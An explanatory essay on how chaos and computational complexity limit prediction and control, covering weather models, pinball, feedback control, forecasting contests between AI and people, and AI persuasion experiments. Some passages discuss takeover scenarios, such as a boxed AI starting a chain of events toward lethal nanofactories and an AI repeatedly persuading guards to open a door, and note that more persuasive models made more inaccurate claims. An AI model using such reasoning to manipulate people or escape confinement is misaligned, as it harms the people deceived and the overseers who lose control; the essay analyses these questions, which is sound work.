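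Pangu-Weather, which has separate versions for different time steps, showed a similar pattern. The version that predicts 24 hours at a time gave skillful forecasts for 9.3 days. The hourly version's forecasts were skillful for only 2.0 days, although its errors grew more like those in a physics-based model. The hourly version takes 24 times as many steps, so its errors can build up more. But this does not explain the result in the simple system, where every network covered the same period and some did better than others with the same time step.

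Hassanzadeh and colleagues think that AI models learn the average effect of small-scale atmospheric processes and avoid the rapid error growth that comes from following them in detail. This makes the models better forecasters, but it does not slow error growth in the real atmosphere. They also trained AI models to run the weather backwards, and one remained accurate for 6.5 days into the past. Physics-based models fail almost immediately when run backwards, because friction and mixing destroy information about earlier states.

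Researchers disagree about whether to fix the omission. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026), which tested four recent models, calls for better physical constraints so that the models can reliably predict weather patterns and extreme events. But in Hassanzadeh and colleagues' experiments, making the models behave more like the physical system made their forecasts worse. The two-week limit is less certain than it once seemed, but nobody has made real forecasts that go far beyond it.

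### Playing pinball without predicting it

The main reply to Heninger is that pinball players don't need to predict many bounces. The pseudonymous writer Gwern objected that the calculation describes a ball with no player, so it can't show how high a player could score. Heninger's conclusion about skill would be the same if the ball became unpredictable after 120 bounces instead of 12, which suggests that the conclusion depends little on the number.

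In the same article, Heninger describes how professionals play pinball. They catch the ball with the flippers, then shoot it up a ramp that scores points and returns it to the flippers. They keep it away from the parts of the table where its motion is chaotic. According to Gwern, they can play this way for days without losing a ball, until they are too tired to go on.

Heninger takes this as support for his view, because players have to avoid the chaos they can't predict. But he also writes that without prediction "you cannot plan a strategy that allows you to perform consistently well", and the professionals are a counterexample. They predict the ball only as far as the next catch, and that is enough for them to play at a very high level.

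Limits on prediction still matter when an agent can't choose which situations it faces. Someone who has bet on where the ball will be after 20 bounces gains nothing from a professional's skill. Heninger notes that some pinball tables release extra balls after a few successful shots, and he guesses that designers do this to bring the chaos back. An opponent could likewise force a stronger player into a situation that neither can predict.

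The forum post *chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* objects that such arguments prove too much, since chaos also limits people, who still achieve a great deal. It also attributes the line "What we cannot predict, we shall control" to the mathematician John von Neumann.

### Feedback control

The usual way to control an unstable system is *feedback*. A controller measures the system, compares the measurement with the target, pushes the system back towards the target, and measures again. A person balancing a broom on one hand does this without knowing where the broom will be in a minute.

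Feedback doesn't remove the exponential growth of errors, but it keeps interrupting it. Let *τ* be the time between a measurement and the correction that follows, and *D* the largest deviation the controller has the force to reverse. The measurement error *ε* must not grow beyond *D* before the correction takes effect, so control requires roughly

$$\tau<\frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\frac{D}{\varepsilon}$$

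The forecast horizon now has to cover only the time until the next correction, not the whole plan. If a player could nudge the pinball after each bounce, measuring its path to within a tenth of a millimeter would be enough. The error would grow to about half a millimeter before the next nudge removed most of it, and the ball could stay between the disks for thousands of bounces.

The formula also implies that doubling a controller's reaction time squares the ratio of *D* to *ε* that it needs. If a ratio of 100 was just enough before, the controller now needs 10,000, which requires a hundred times as much precision or enough force to reverse deviations a hundred times larger. A fast controller can therefore succeed with crude measurements and weak pushes.

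### The Ott–Grebogi–Yorke method

In 1990 the physicists Edward Ott, Celso Grebogi and James Yorke showed that very small adjustments can control a chaotic system. Such a system usually has many regular cycles that it could follow forever if nothing disturbed it. It never stays on one, because the slightest deviation grows, but it eventually passes close to each of them. The method is to choose a useful cycle, wait until the system comes near it, and then make a small adjustment on every round to keep it there.

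A simple model of an insect population illustrates this. Let *x* be this year's population as a fraction of the most that the habitat can hold, and suppose next year's is

$$x_{\text{next}}=3.9\,x\,(1-x)$$

The population varies chaotically from year to year, but it would stay constant at a particular value, 0.7436 to four decimal places. A small deviation from that value changes sign every year and becomes 1.9 times as large, so a population of 0.7446 would fall to 0.7417 the next year, then rise to a value further above 0.7436 than before.

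Now suppose a biologist can change the growth rate, 3.9, by up to 1%, perhaps by adding or removing food. When the population is 0.7446, raising the rate to 3.91 brings the next year's population back to the target, 0.7436. In general, the biologist multiplies the population's deviation from the target by ten and adds the result to the growth rate. This works only when the population is within about 0.004 of the target, so the biologist has to wait until it fluctuates into that range. If the biologist could change the growth rate by only 0.5%, the range would be half as wide and the wait about twice as long.

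If the biologist counts the insects to within 0.001, this rule keeps the population within about 0.002 of the target for as long as the counting continues. A forecast from a single, equally accurate count would be useless after about ten years.

The biologist needs to know the target and how fast deviations from it grow, but can estimate both from past counts without knowing the equation. Also in 1990, the physicists William Ditto, Steven Rauseo and Mark Spano used the method to make a chaotically swaying metal ribbon move in a regular cycle by slightly varying a magnetic field.

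### Kapitza's pendulum

A system can sometimes be stabilized without any measurement. A pendulum balanced upright normally falls over at the slightest touch. In 1951 the Soviet physicist Pyotr Kapitza explained why it can stay upright if a motor shakes its pivot up and down fast enough. When the pendulum leans, the shaking pushes it alternately towards and away from the vertical, and over each vibration the pushes towards the vertical are slightly stronger.

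For a simple pendulum of length *ℓ*, the condition is

$$a^2\omega^2>2g\ell$$

where *a* is how far the pivot moves from its middle position, *ω* is 2π times the number of vibrations per second, and *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. A 20-centimeter pendulum whose pivot moves one centimeter each way needs about 32 vibrations per second. The motor needs no sensor and no information about which way the pendulum is leaning.

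A single pendulum like this is unstable rather than chaotic. But a double pendulum, which has a second pendulum hanging from the end of the first, is a standard example of chaos. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* points out that rapid vibration can hold a double pendulum upright too. The vibration makes the chaotic system predictable, so the limit on predicting its original motion no longer matters.

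### Short forecasts and repeated adjustment

Even an agent that can't influence a system can make up for poor long-range forecasts by changing its own plans. The economists Antony Millner and Daniel Heyen studied this in a paper that the American Economic Association summarized in 2021. In their model, a decision-maker does best when its choice suits the current state of the world, which keeps changing. The decision-maker receives new forecasts for each later period in every period, and it can adjust its choice at a cost.

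Long-range forecasts are useful when sudden changes cost more than gradual ones. Suppose a town has to raise its sea wall by 4 meters, and the cost of each year's work is the square of the height added. Doing it all in one year costs 16 units, while adding a meter a year for four years costs only 4, so four years' warning could save the town 12. If adjustment were free, only the forecast for the next period would matter, because a better forecast of each later period would arrive in time to act on it.

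Millner and Heyen assumed costs of this kind, which favor long-range forecasts. They still found that predicting the near future can matter much more than predicting the distant future, even when adjustments are expensive, the distant future is very uncertain, and the decision-maker cares a lot about it.

Their result depends on being able to adjust repeatedly. AEA gives the example of a farmer who must choose a crop at the start of the season and can't change it two months later. For an agent that likewise gets only one attempt, the limit on long-range prediction also limits what it can achieve.

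### What control requires

To control a chaotic system through feedback, an agent must be able to observe it often, act before errors grow too large, push hard enough to correct them, and have access to the system. AI Impacts notes that such control requires being able to put a signal into the system. A pinball player could control the ball with a strong magnet under the table, but the rules forbid it.

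Weather forecasters can observe the atmosphere in detail but have little power to change it. Vonich and Hakim could change temperature and wind worldwide because they were changing numbers in a computer. Warming the real atmosphere by a tenth of a degree would take nearly as much energy as humanity uses in a year. Because small changes grow in a chaotic system, a much smaller push could be enough, but only if someone can work out which push will have the desired effect. *Guided Diffusion Sampling for Precipitation Forecast Interventions* (2026) looks for small, physically plausible changes to the atmosphere that would alter a forecast of rain. Even if the method finds them, it will have changed only an AI model's forecast, and changing the actual rain is much harder. AI Impacts says that cloud seeding gives people some control over the weather, but that they would need to adjust it daily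 as new errors grow.

Stories about superintelligence sometimes involve plans that have no feedback. In one that AI Impacts describes, an AI locked in a box says something that slightly changes its listener's tone of voice with the next person they meet, which starts a chain of events that ends with nanofactories that can kill everyone. AI Impacts calls this kind of plan ridiculous because the chain would pass through systems that no intelligence can predict. The AI would have to foresee the whole chain, since it can't watch what happens or step in when something goes wrong. An AI that talked to many people every day and saw how they responded would have a much easier task, because it could revise its plan after each conversation.

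Opponents can use feedback too. If one agent gives a system a tiny push and hopes that chaos will magnify it, another that is watching can cancel the effect with an equally tiny push, as the biologist does with the insects. The second agent can do this without understanding the first one's plan, as long as it notices the deviation before it grows too large to reverse. A less intelligent agent with better sensors and faster reactions could therefore win.

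Controlling a chaotic system may take very little intelligence once someone has found the method. The biologist does one multiplication a year, and Kapitza's pendulum needs only a motor. Greater intelligence would help more with discovering such methods, or with noticing, as the pinball professionals did, that the chaos can be avoided altogether.

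## Forecasting and persuading people

The details of human affairs are as hard to predict as the weather, and people can also change their behavior in response to a forecast. An agent that wants to influence people has to cope with both difficulties.

### Why forecasts about people go wrong

Irreducible error in forecasts about people comes partly from missing data. A school's records may not show that a pupil's parents are about to separate. Someone who interviewed the family might find out, so this error is irreducible only for a forecaster who has nothing but the records. Other errors come from chance events that no interview would reveal, such as a car accident on the way to an exam.

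People's reactions to the forecast are another source of error. Suppose a candidate would get 60% of the vote if nobody published a forecast, but each point above 50 in a published forecast lowers the candidate's result by half a point because some complacent supporters stay at home. If a forecaster publishes 60%, the result will be 55%, but a published forecast of 56.7% will be correct. Herbert Simon proved in *Bandwagon and Underdog Effects and the Possibility of Election Predictions* (1954) that an accurate public forecast exists as long as small changes in the forecast cause only small changes in the result.

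Sometimes neither possible forecast can come true. If drivers flock to any road that an app predicts will be clear and avoid any road it predicts will be busy, either prediction will be wrong. Similarly, AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023) points out that if someone found a pattern in financial market prices, people would probably trade on it until it disappeared. A trader can keep a forecast secret, but large trades based on it still move the price.

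### Why a score can't reveal the ceiling

Forecasters often measure accuracy with the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the probability they gave and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. For a single event, the expected score is

$$E[(p-x)^2]=q(1-q)+(p-q)^2$$

where *x* is the outcome, *p* is the forecast, and *q* is the best probability anyone could give with the available information. The term *q*(1 − *q*) is the irreducible error, and (*p* − *q*)² is the forecaster's own mistake. Nobody can observe *q*, so the score reveals only the total.

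Suppose a forecaster gives a 70% chance to each of 1,000 events, and 700 of them happen. The Brier score is 0.21. Perhaps 70% was the best possible forecast for every event. Or perhaps a better analyst with the same information could have identified exactly which 700 would happen and scored a perfect 0. The forecasts, outcomes and score are the same in both cases.

If someone else gets a clearly better score on the same events with the same information, the first forecaster was below the ceiling. If nobody does, the forecasters may all be at the ceiling, or they may all be missing the same thing. The evidence for a ceiling gets stronger as people try more varied methods and still fail to improve their scores.

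A good test score can also overstate how well a program predicts. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by Narayanan and Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes a program for predicting sepsis that seemed accurate in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so the tests gave it information that would not yet exist when a prediction was needed.

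### The Fragile Families Challenge

The best-known attempt to find the limits of social prediction is the Fragile Families Challenge, described in *Measuring the Predictability of Life Outcomes with a Scientific Mass Collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg et al., 2020). It used data from a study that had followed thousands of American children born around 2000. The organizers gave 160 research teams almost 13,000 variables about 4,242 families, covering the child's birth to age nine. The teams had to predict six outcomes at age 15, including the child's grades, the family's material hardship, and whether the family had been evicted.

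The teams could see the outcomes for half of the families. The organizers scored the teams' predictions for families whose outcomes they had kept hidden. A score of 1 meant perfect prediction, and 0 meant no better than guessing the average every time. The best scores were only about 0.2 for hardship and grades and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A simple statistical model with four variables chosen by experts did almost as well as the best team.

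The teams used very different methods, but their predictions were closer to one another than to the actual outcomes, and they were mostly wrong about the same families. This is some evidence of a limit on how accurately anyone could predict outcomes from these data. It is weaker evidence about what anyone could learn from better data, or from asking millions of families the same questions. With so few families and so many variables, it would be hard to tell a faint pattern from a coincidence, even with an excellent method.

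Lundberg and colleagues later interviewed 40 of the families to find out what the predictions had missed. In *The Origins of Unpredictability in Life Outcome Prediction Tasks* (2024), they separated irreducible error from error in learning the patterns, and concluded that many life outcomes are likely to be unpredictable even with large datasets and complex algorithms.

Larger datasets have helped predict some outcomes. In *Using Sequences of Life-Events to Predict Human Lives*, Savcisens and colleagues (2024) trained a model on Danish national records of people's health, jobs and income. They tested it on people aged 35 to 65, half of whom had died within four years. The model correctly predicted whether a person would die in that period about 78% of the time, clearly better than older methods. This shows that results from one set of data and outcomes don't set a limit for all social prediction.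 The Fragile Families teams may still have been unable to do better, because death is a different outcome from school grades and the scoring was different too.

### Forecasting contests between AI and people

Narayanan and Kapoor predicted in their 2025 essay that AI would not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the humans worked in teams and had simple automated tools. The forecasting platform Metaculus has been running a similar comparison, between a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best AI bots, on questions about politics, business, science and other subjects.

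For each question, Metaculus divides the probability the bots gave the actual outcome by the probability the professionals gave it, takes the natural logarithm, and multiplies by 100. A score of −20 means the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals did. The table shows the average scores from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026).

| Season | Bots' score against professionals |
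|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

The summer result is a statistical tie. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. Adding more bots to the team didn't help, and a team of all 274 scored −12.1.

AI did better in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest open to humans and AIs. In spring 2026 humans took the top two places and an AI came third, according to *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. An AI won for the first time that summer, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026), and AFP reported that another AI came second. But each Cup has only about 50 questions, so luck matters a lot. Humans still held second and third place on August 20, as the leaderboard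 reproduced in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) shows. De Neufville, a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, wrote a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters, but now thinks they are close.

*Superforecasters* are people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* announced that several AI systems were statistically tied with them on the institute's own test. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects in its reply, *Not So Fast*, that the human forecasts date from 2024 and came from people working largely alone. The institute acknowledges that its comparison depends on a statistical extrapolation that becomes less reliable with time.

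Good Judgment also objects that the AI systems may be copying prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price serves as a forecast. Some ForecastBench questions come from these markets, and the forecasts of one older model, GPT-4.5, almost perfectly matched the prices it was shown. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) checked 527 forecasters on the test and found that none reliably beat the price it was given. The superforecasters and the best AI system came close. Their similar scores on these questions may show only that neither added much to the market's forecast.

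Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would never pull clearly ahead. That has held so far, since a tie between teams is not a meaningful win for AI. But the tie came after rapid improvement in AI, so it gives little reason to be confident that the prediction will keep holding.

### A shared ceiling or two crossing curves

The Economist's *Stižu superprognostičari* (2026) describes the key question as whether forecasting has limits that neither people nor AI can pass. If people were already near such a limit, AI would catch up with them and then stop improving; otherwise, it would keep improving. AI would draw level with people in either case, so a tie alone wouldn't show whether people are near a limit.

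The Metaculus results can't yet distinguish them. The bots gained one point between spring and summer 2026, which could be chance. Wilson's figures imply that the summer result was uncertain by about six points in either direction, so a small lead for either side could easily have looked like a tie. Halving that uncertainty would take about four times as many questions.

More seasons would help show whether forecasting accuracy has reached a ceiling. If the bots' lead stayed near zero while AI models kept getting better at other things, a ceiling would become more likely. If the bots won by a growing margin, that would show that people had been below the ceiling. The professionals might also start relying on bots, so a continuing tie would be more informative if some professionals worked without AI.

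Another test would be to average the two teams' forecasts. If both teams were already using the available information perfectly, they would give the same probabilities, and averaging them would change nothing. If they often disagreed and the average was reliably more accurate than either team's forecasts, then neither team was using all the information perfectly.

Some evidence already suggests that forecasters have not reached the limit. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In summer 2026 they gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of math problems, by the end of the year. Forecasters could learn to correct an error that always goes in the same direction, although Alexander adds that some experts don't think there is a problem.

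The case for a low ceiling on forecasting skill comes partly from a 2010 study that Daniel Reeves co-wrote. It found that prediction markets had only 3% less error than simple statistical models on American football games, and 6% less on movie ticket sales. *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* replies that sports leagues deliberately make games hard to predict, for example by capping salaries to keep teams evenly matched. World events leave more room for skill. The best forecasters beat simple guesses by about 0.04 Brier points in sports, but Metaculus professionals beat them by 0.13 on world events.

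The same post estimates how good AI might become at forecasting, on a rough scale where the average person scores 0, professional forecasters score 35 and perfection is 100. If AI improves on the best people by as much as prediction markets improved on simple models, it would score 56. If its advantage is like that of chess programs over human champions, it would score about 85. When a market gives a 50% chance to an event that is going to happen, AIs with these two scores would on average give it 54% and 62%. Both scores are based on analogies rather than measurements. The post gives about a 70% chance that AI will far surpass top humans.

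A small advantage can produce large gains if an agent can use it repeatedly. Suppose a market gives each of 1,000 events a 50% chance when the true chance is 54%. Someone who knew this and bet 8% of their money on each event in turn would typically end up with about 25 times their starting amount. In practice, such bets would move the prices, so the gains would shrink as the stakes grew. *Limits of the Technological Singularity* (2020) argues that superintelligent machines would be only modestly better than people at prediction and would therefore be unlikely to outsmart or manipulate them. But the paper also says that a chess player who finds a better move than the opponent just 5% of the time, and never a worse one, would win 60% to 70% of games.

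Some human experts may be missing easy improvements to their forecasts. Roberts (2026), in *I tested an AI startup that claimed it could beat Wall Street*, found that the startup's AI forecast company earnings more accurately than analysts 40 times out of 50, which is very unlikely to be luck alone. But most large American companies report earnings above the analysts' estimates, so an AI could often win by guessing slightly higher. The result suggests that the analysts' forecasts could have been more accurate, but it doesn't show how accurate forecasts can get.

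Most contests also leave out the kind of forecast an agent needs to act. To choose between two policies, a government needs to know what would happen under each. According to Alexander, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI on such "if" questions around 2025 and found that it did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Even a correct answer to an "if" question can mislead. A bad economy might help the opposition win an election and continue afterwards, so the economy would tend to be worse after an opposition win even if the opposition did no harm. The institute is using a strategy game to study cause and effect directly, because researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and play on.

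### Chaos in the brain

An agent that wants to influence someone needs to predict how that person will respond. AI Impacts argues, much as Heninger does about pinball, that chaos in the brain makes it impossible to predict or control a person completely.

There is good evidence of chaos in parts of the nervous system. When a light flashes fewer than nine times a second, cells in the retina respond to each flash in the same way. Above that rate, the response repeats only every second flash, then every fourth. Above 15 flashes a second, it becomes chaotic. The evidence for the whole brain is less clear. Electrical recordings show chaos during epileptic seizures, but researchers disagree about whether normal brain activity is chaotic.

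Controlling a chaotic brain could take more than one correction a second, and the corrections must act on whatever the chaos is amplifying. If it amplifies the random motion of atoms inside the brain, a manipulator would have to adjust individual atoms, which can't be done by talking. But if those motions average out at a larger scale, such as the firing of neurons, the remaining uncertainty comes from the person's surroundings, which a manipulator may be able to control. AI Impacts also accepts that some human behavior is easy to predict, even far in advance.

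To persuade people, an advertiser or a political campaign needs only to change the average response, not control each person's. Suppose a message raises each of 10,000 people's chance of supporting a policy from 50% to 55%. Nobody can say which people will change their minds, but if they decide independently, there is about a 95% chance that between 5,400 and 5,600 of them will support the policy.

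Chaos matters more when a plan depends on one person's decision at one moment. Even then, an agent may be able to try again or approach someone else. If each of 100 guards has an independent 5% chance of agreeing to open a door, the chance that at least one agrees is over 99%. That chance would be lower if the first guard to refuse warned the others.

### Experiments on political persuasion

The largest experiments on AI persuasion measure average effects of this kind. In *Scaling Language Model Size Yields Diminishing Returns for Single-Message Political Persuasion* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 24 language models write messages about ten American political issues and showed the messages to about 26,000 people. The largest models were barely more persuasive than models a tenth of their size. Most of the larger models' advantage came from writing coherently and staying on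 the subject, which the best models already did almost perfectly.

Conversation left more room for improvement. For *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues had almost 77,000 people in Britain talk to one of 19 models about a political issue. They then compared these people's opinions with those of people whom no model had tried to persuade. They also tested two of the models with a single written message, and found them 41% and 52% more persuasive in conversation. Between 36% and 42% of the conversations' effect remained a month later.

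Each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model added about 1.6 points of persuasion on a 100-point scale. Each additional unit of computing power therefore added less than the one before, but if effective compute keeps growing tenfold a year, this effect alone would add about 1.6 points a year.

Other changes made a larger difference. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive. Telling a model to use as many facts as possible made it 27% more persuasive than giving it a basic instruction to persuade. In one training method, a model wrote several possible replies and sent the one that a second model predicted would be most persuasive. This method made a small model that can run on a laptop about as persuasive as a 2024 version of GPT-4o. So a specialized model with little general intelligence can match a much more intelligent one at this task.

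Tailoring the arguments to the individual added less than one point on average. This supports the reply to the argument from chaos, because the models changed people's opinions without needing detailed information about how each person thinks.

Combining the most effective techniques shifted opinions by about 16 points on average, and by about 26 points among people who had initially disagreed. But nearly a third of the factual claims in those conversations were inaccurate. Across the experiments, techniques that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate.

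These effects would probably be smaller outside an experiment, where people can stop listening. The researchers paid participants, and few voters would choose to spend several minutes arguing with a political chatbot. Established opinions are also harder to change. *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) tested chatbots before three national elections. In the United States, a chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, and one supporting Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards Trump. In Canada and Poland, chatbots moved opposing voters about 10 points.

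Narayanan and Kapoor also predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own self-interest. They note that participants in experiments usually lose nothing by changing their opinions. Schoenegger and colleagues came closer to testing the prediction in *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (2025). They paid people for correct answers in a quiz, while a human or Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to talk them into a particular answer, which was sometimes wrong. Claude succeeded about 8 percentage points more often than the humans, who were also paid for succeeding, and its wrong advice cost people more of their bonuses. But the human persuaders were ordinary participants, not trained persuaders, and the people they misled lost only small sums.

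## Problems that are hard for any computer

Some problems stay hard even for an agent that has all the relevant information, because finding the answer takes too much computation or because no general method for solving them can exist. A more intelligent agent can't remove these limits, but it can sometimes find a way to reach its goal without solving the problem.

### Questions that no program can always answer

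In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. This task is called the *halting problem*. If a checker could always do it correctly, a programmer could use the checker to write a contrary program. The contrary program would read the text of any program and use the checker to find out whether that program would stop when given its own text as input. If so, the contrary program would run forever, and otherwise it would stop. When the contrary program is given its own text, the checker's result is wrong either way, so the checker can't exist.

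Such a checker could have settled Goldbach's conjecture, which says that every even number from 4 upwards is the sum of two primes. A mathematician could write a program that tests these numbers in turn and stops only if it finds a counterexample, then use the checker to find out whether the program ever stops.

In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended Turing's result to almost every question about what programs do. For example, no program can correctly tell whether any given program will ever print the word "attack". If one could, it would solve the halting problem. Someone could take any program, silence its output, and add a final instruction to print "attack", so that the new program prints the word only if the original stops. A similar argument works for any kind of behavior that some programs show and others don't, so nobody can build a tool that correctly sorts all possible programs into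 safe and unsafe.

Both theorems are about a single method that has to work for every program. A tool can still give correct answers for many programs and return "don't know" for the rest. Programmers can also make the answer obvious in advance, for instance by adding a timer that stops the program after an hour.

Ganguly uses the halting problem to argue that no agent, however much computing power it has, can work out for every chaotic environment how far ahead it can predict. The argument is only a proof sketch, and even a complete proof would not rule out good estimates for particular environments, such as the atmosphere.

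Real computers also have finite memory. A machine with *n* bits of memory and no outside input has 2<sup>*n*</sup> possible states, so within that many steps it must either stop or return to an earlier state and repeat itself forever. Watching it for long enough would therefore show whether it stops. But 300 bits allow about 2 × 10<sup>90</sup> states, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, so the obstacle for real machines is the time this would take.

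### Searches that double with each added choice

Suppose a plan depends on 60 yes-or-no choices, and the only way to find a good combination is to try them all. Each additional choice doubles the number of combinations. A computer a thousand times as powerful can therefore handle only about ten more choices, because ten doublings multiply the work by 1,024.

The table contrasts this with problems in which the work grows as a power of the problem's size, *n*. Each column starts with a computer that can solve problems up to *n* = 60.

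| Computing power | Work grows as *n*² | Work grows as *n*³ | Work grows as 2<sup>*n*</sup> |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| 1,000 times as much | 1,897 | 600 | 70 |
| 1,000,000 times as much | 60,000 | 6,000 | 80 |
| 10,000,000,000 times as much | 6,000,000 | 129,000 | 93 |

The last row matches the growth in effective compute that Genewein and colleagues calculate for the next decade if the past decade's trends continue.

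A better method can help much more than a better machine. Suppose someone wants to find which of 60 numbers add up to a particular total. Trying every selection takes about a billion billion steps. A faster method splits the numbers into two groups of 30 and lists all the possible sums in each group, about a billion per list. It sorts one list, then searches it for the amount that each sum in the other list needs to reach the total. This takes fewer than a hundred billion steps. The work doubles with every two added numbers instead of every one, so with enough memory the same computer can handle about twice as many numbers. But a thousandfold increase in computing power adds only about 20 more.

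*P* is the set of problems that a computer can solve in *polynomial time*, meaning that the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. *NP* is the set of problems whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time, whether or not it can find them that fast. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, the theorist Lance Fortnow gives the example of someone at Facebook's parent company who has to find 300 users who are all friends with one another. Checking a proposed group is easy, since it means looking at only 44,850 pairs. But even 1,000 users form more than 10<sup>263</sup> possible groups of 300, and Fortnow says that nobody knows a method significantly faster than trying them all.

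Tens of thousands of other problems, including the travelling salesman problem, are equivalent to this one. A polynomial-time method for any of them would give one for all of them, and for every other problem in NP. Most experts believe no such method exists, which would mean that P and NP are different, but nobody has proved it.

*PSPACE* is the set of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes all of NP, because a computer can reuse the same memory to check each candidate solution in turn. It also includes perfect play in many board games. Nobody has proved that even PSPACE is larger than P.

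### Physical limits on computing

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of information releases a minimum amount of heat:

$$E=kT\ln 2$$

Here *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the temperature. At room temperature the minimum is about 3 × 10<sup>−21</sup> joules. A computer that used the Sun's entire output for a year, and erased only one bit for each combination it tried, could try every combination of about 181 yes-or-no choices.

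Landauer's limit applies only to erasing information, and a computer that never erased anything could in principle use less energy. Hans Bremermann, who worked on the limits of computing in the 1960s, estimated the fastest rate at which matter can process information. His limit is *c*²/*h* for each kilogram, where *c* is the speed of light and *h* is Planck's constant, or about 1.4 × 10<sup>50</sup> bits per second. At that rate, a computer with the mass of the Earth could process about 2.6 × 10<sup>92</sup> bits in ten billion years. If checking each combination took one bit, the computer could try every combination of 307 yes-or-no choices in that time.

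These limits mean that no computer will ever try every combination of 400 choices, but they leave plenty of room for faster machines. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, uses about 700 watts to do roughly 10<sup>15</sup> calculations a second. At Landauer's minimum, the energy it uses for one calculation would be enough to erase about 240 million bits.

### Large problems that computers have solved

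In 2006 David Applegate and colleagues found the shortest possible tour of 85,900 points in a chip-design problem. The number of possible tours has more than 386,000 digits, so not even Bremermann's Earth-sized computer could have tried them all.

The Concorde program finds the shortest tour without trying every possible tour. It starts with a good tour, and the shortest can't be longer than that. Then it solves an easier problem that also allows impossible tours, such as one that uses half of a road. Because the easier problem allows every real tour too, the length of its best solution is a lower limit on the length of the shortest real tour. The program then adds rules that every real tour obeys but the impossible solution breaks, and solves the problem again. It may also split the problem into cases. When the lower limit reaches the length of the best real tour found, that tour must be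 the shortest. The calculation still took about 136 years of computing time, divided among many processors.

The result is consistent with the belief that P and NP differ. If they do, every method takes more than polynomial time on *some* maps, which theorists call *worst-case hardness*. But those maps may look nothing like the ones people care about.

An extreme example comes from *linear programming*, which finds the best plan when the goal and all the limits are simple weighted sums, such as the most profitable mix of products from a fixed supply of steel and labor. The traditional method, *simplex*, treats the possible plans as a many-sided solid and walks along its edges from corner to corner. In November 2026, OpenAI proved that on some solids even the shortest walk between two corners takes more than a polynomial number of steps. Huiberts explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is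 solved! And strongly poly LP!* that this rules out a polynomial-time version of the traditional method. But the smallest solid in OpenAI's proof has 10 to the power 10<sup>19</sup> dimensions, according to an AI model Huiberts consulted. Real simplex programs also don't work in the traditional way. Many slightly change the limits before they start, and Huiberts and colleagues had already proved that a version that does this runs in polynomial time.

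People often don't need an exact answer. For a tour of 1.9 million places around the world, the best known route is at most 0.05% longer than the shortest possible one. But approximation has limits too. Suppose someone wants to divide people into two teams so that as many pairs of rivals as possible are on opposite teams. A known method always separates at least 87.8% as many rival pairs as the best division would. A proof that OpenAI released in October 2026 implies that guaranteeing anything better is as hard as solving every problem in NP. Aaronson (2026) says in *The Mathocalypse* that the same is true of a whole range of problems. These limits apply to the worst case, and a program may do far better than its guarantee on ordinary cases.

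An agent may also be free to change the problem. A delivery company that can't find the best route for one van can add a second van or let customers choose another day. Gwern makes several such points in *Complexity no Bar to AI* (2014), which argues against using complexity theory to dismiss the danger from AI. He also notes that the theory leaves out constant factors. A program that takes a minute and one that takes a year count as equally efficient if their running times grow in the same way as the problem gets larger, but the difference could decide a contest between them. People face the same limits, so a machine could gain a large advantage by solving hard problems only slightly better than they do.

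In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow now finds it difficult to think of anything practical people could do with a proof that P equals NP, apart from breaking codes, that they can't already do by other methods.

### Codes designed to be hard to break

Codebreaking is an exception because cryptographers look for problems that are hard in almost every case. Users pick their keys at random, so if only a few keys were hard to find, an attacker could read most messages. Even a proof that P and NP differ would not guarantee security, because it would show only that some cases are hard.

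A good code is easy to use but takes an enormous amount of work to break. A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10<sup>38</sup> possible values, so a machine that tried a billion billion keys a second would take about ten trillion years to try them all. Doubling the key's length squares the number of possible values but makes encryption only a little slower. So a person with a cheap phone can protect a message from a far more intelligent opponent, as long as the opponent has no better method than trying keys.

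That condition is hard to verify. Nobody has yet proved even one code secure when its key is much shorter than the message, and such a proof would also show that P and NP differ. The evidence that a code is secure is mostly that many experts have tried and failed to break it.

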